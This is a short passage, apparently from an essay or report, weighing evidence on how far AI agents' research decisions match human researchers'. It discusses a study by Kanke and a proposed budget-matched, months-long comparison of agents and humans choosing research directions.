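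The evidence so far favours a partial overlap, strongest for decisions that depend on whether a particular method will work. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that took minutes or days. Only 5% of Kanke's experiments opened a new direction, so even that study provides little evidence about choosing one. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it change course after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison. A laboratory could run this test over several months, with enough money for an agent to abandon one direction and start another. That would test something closer to strategy, but would give far fewer results for the same money.
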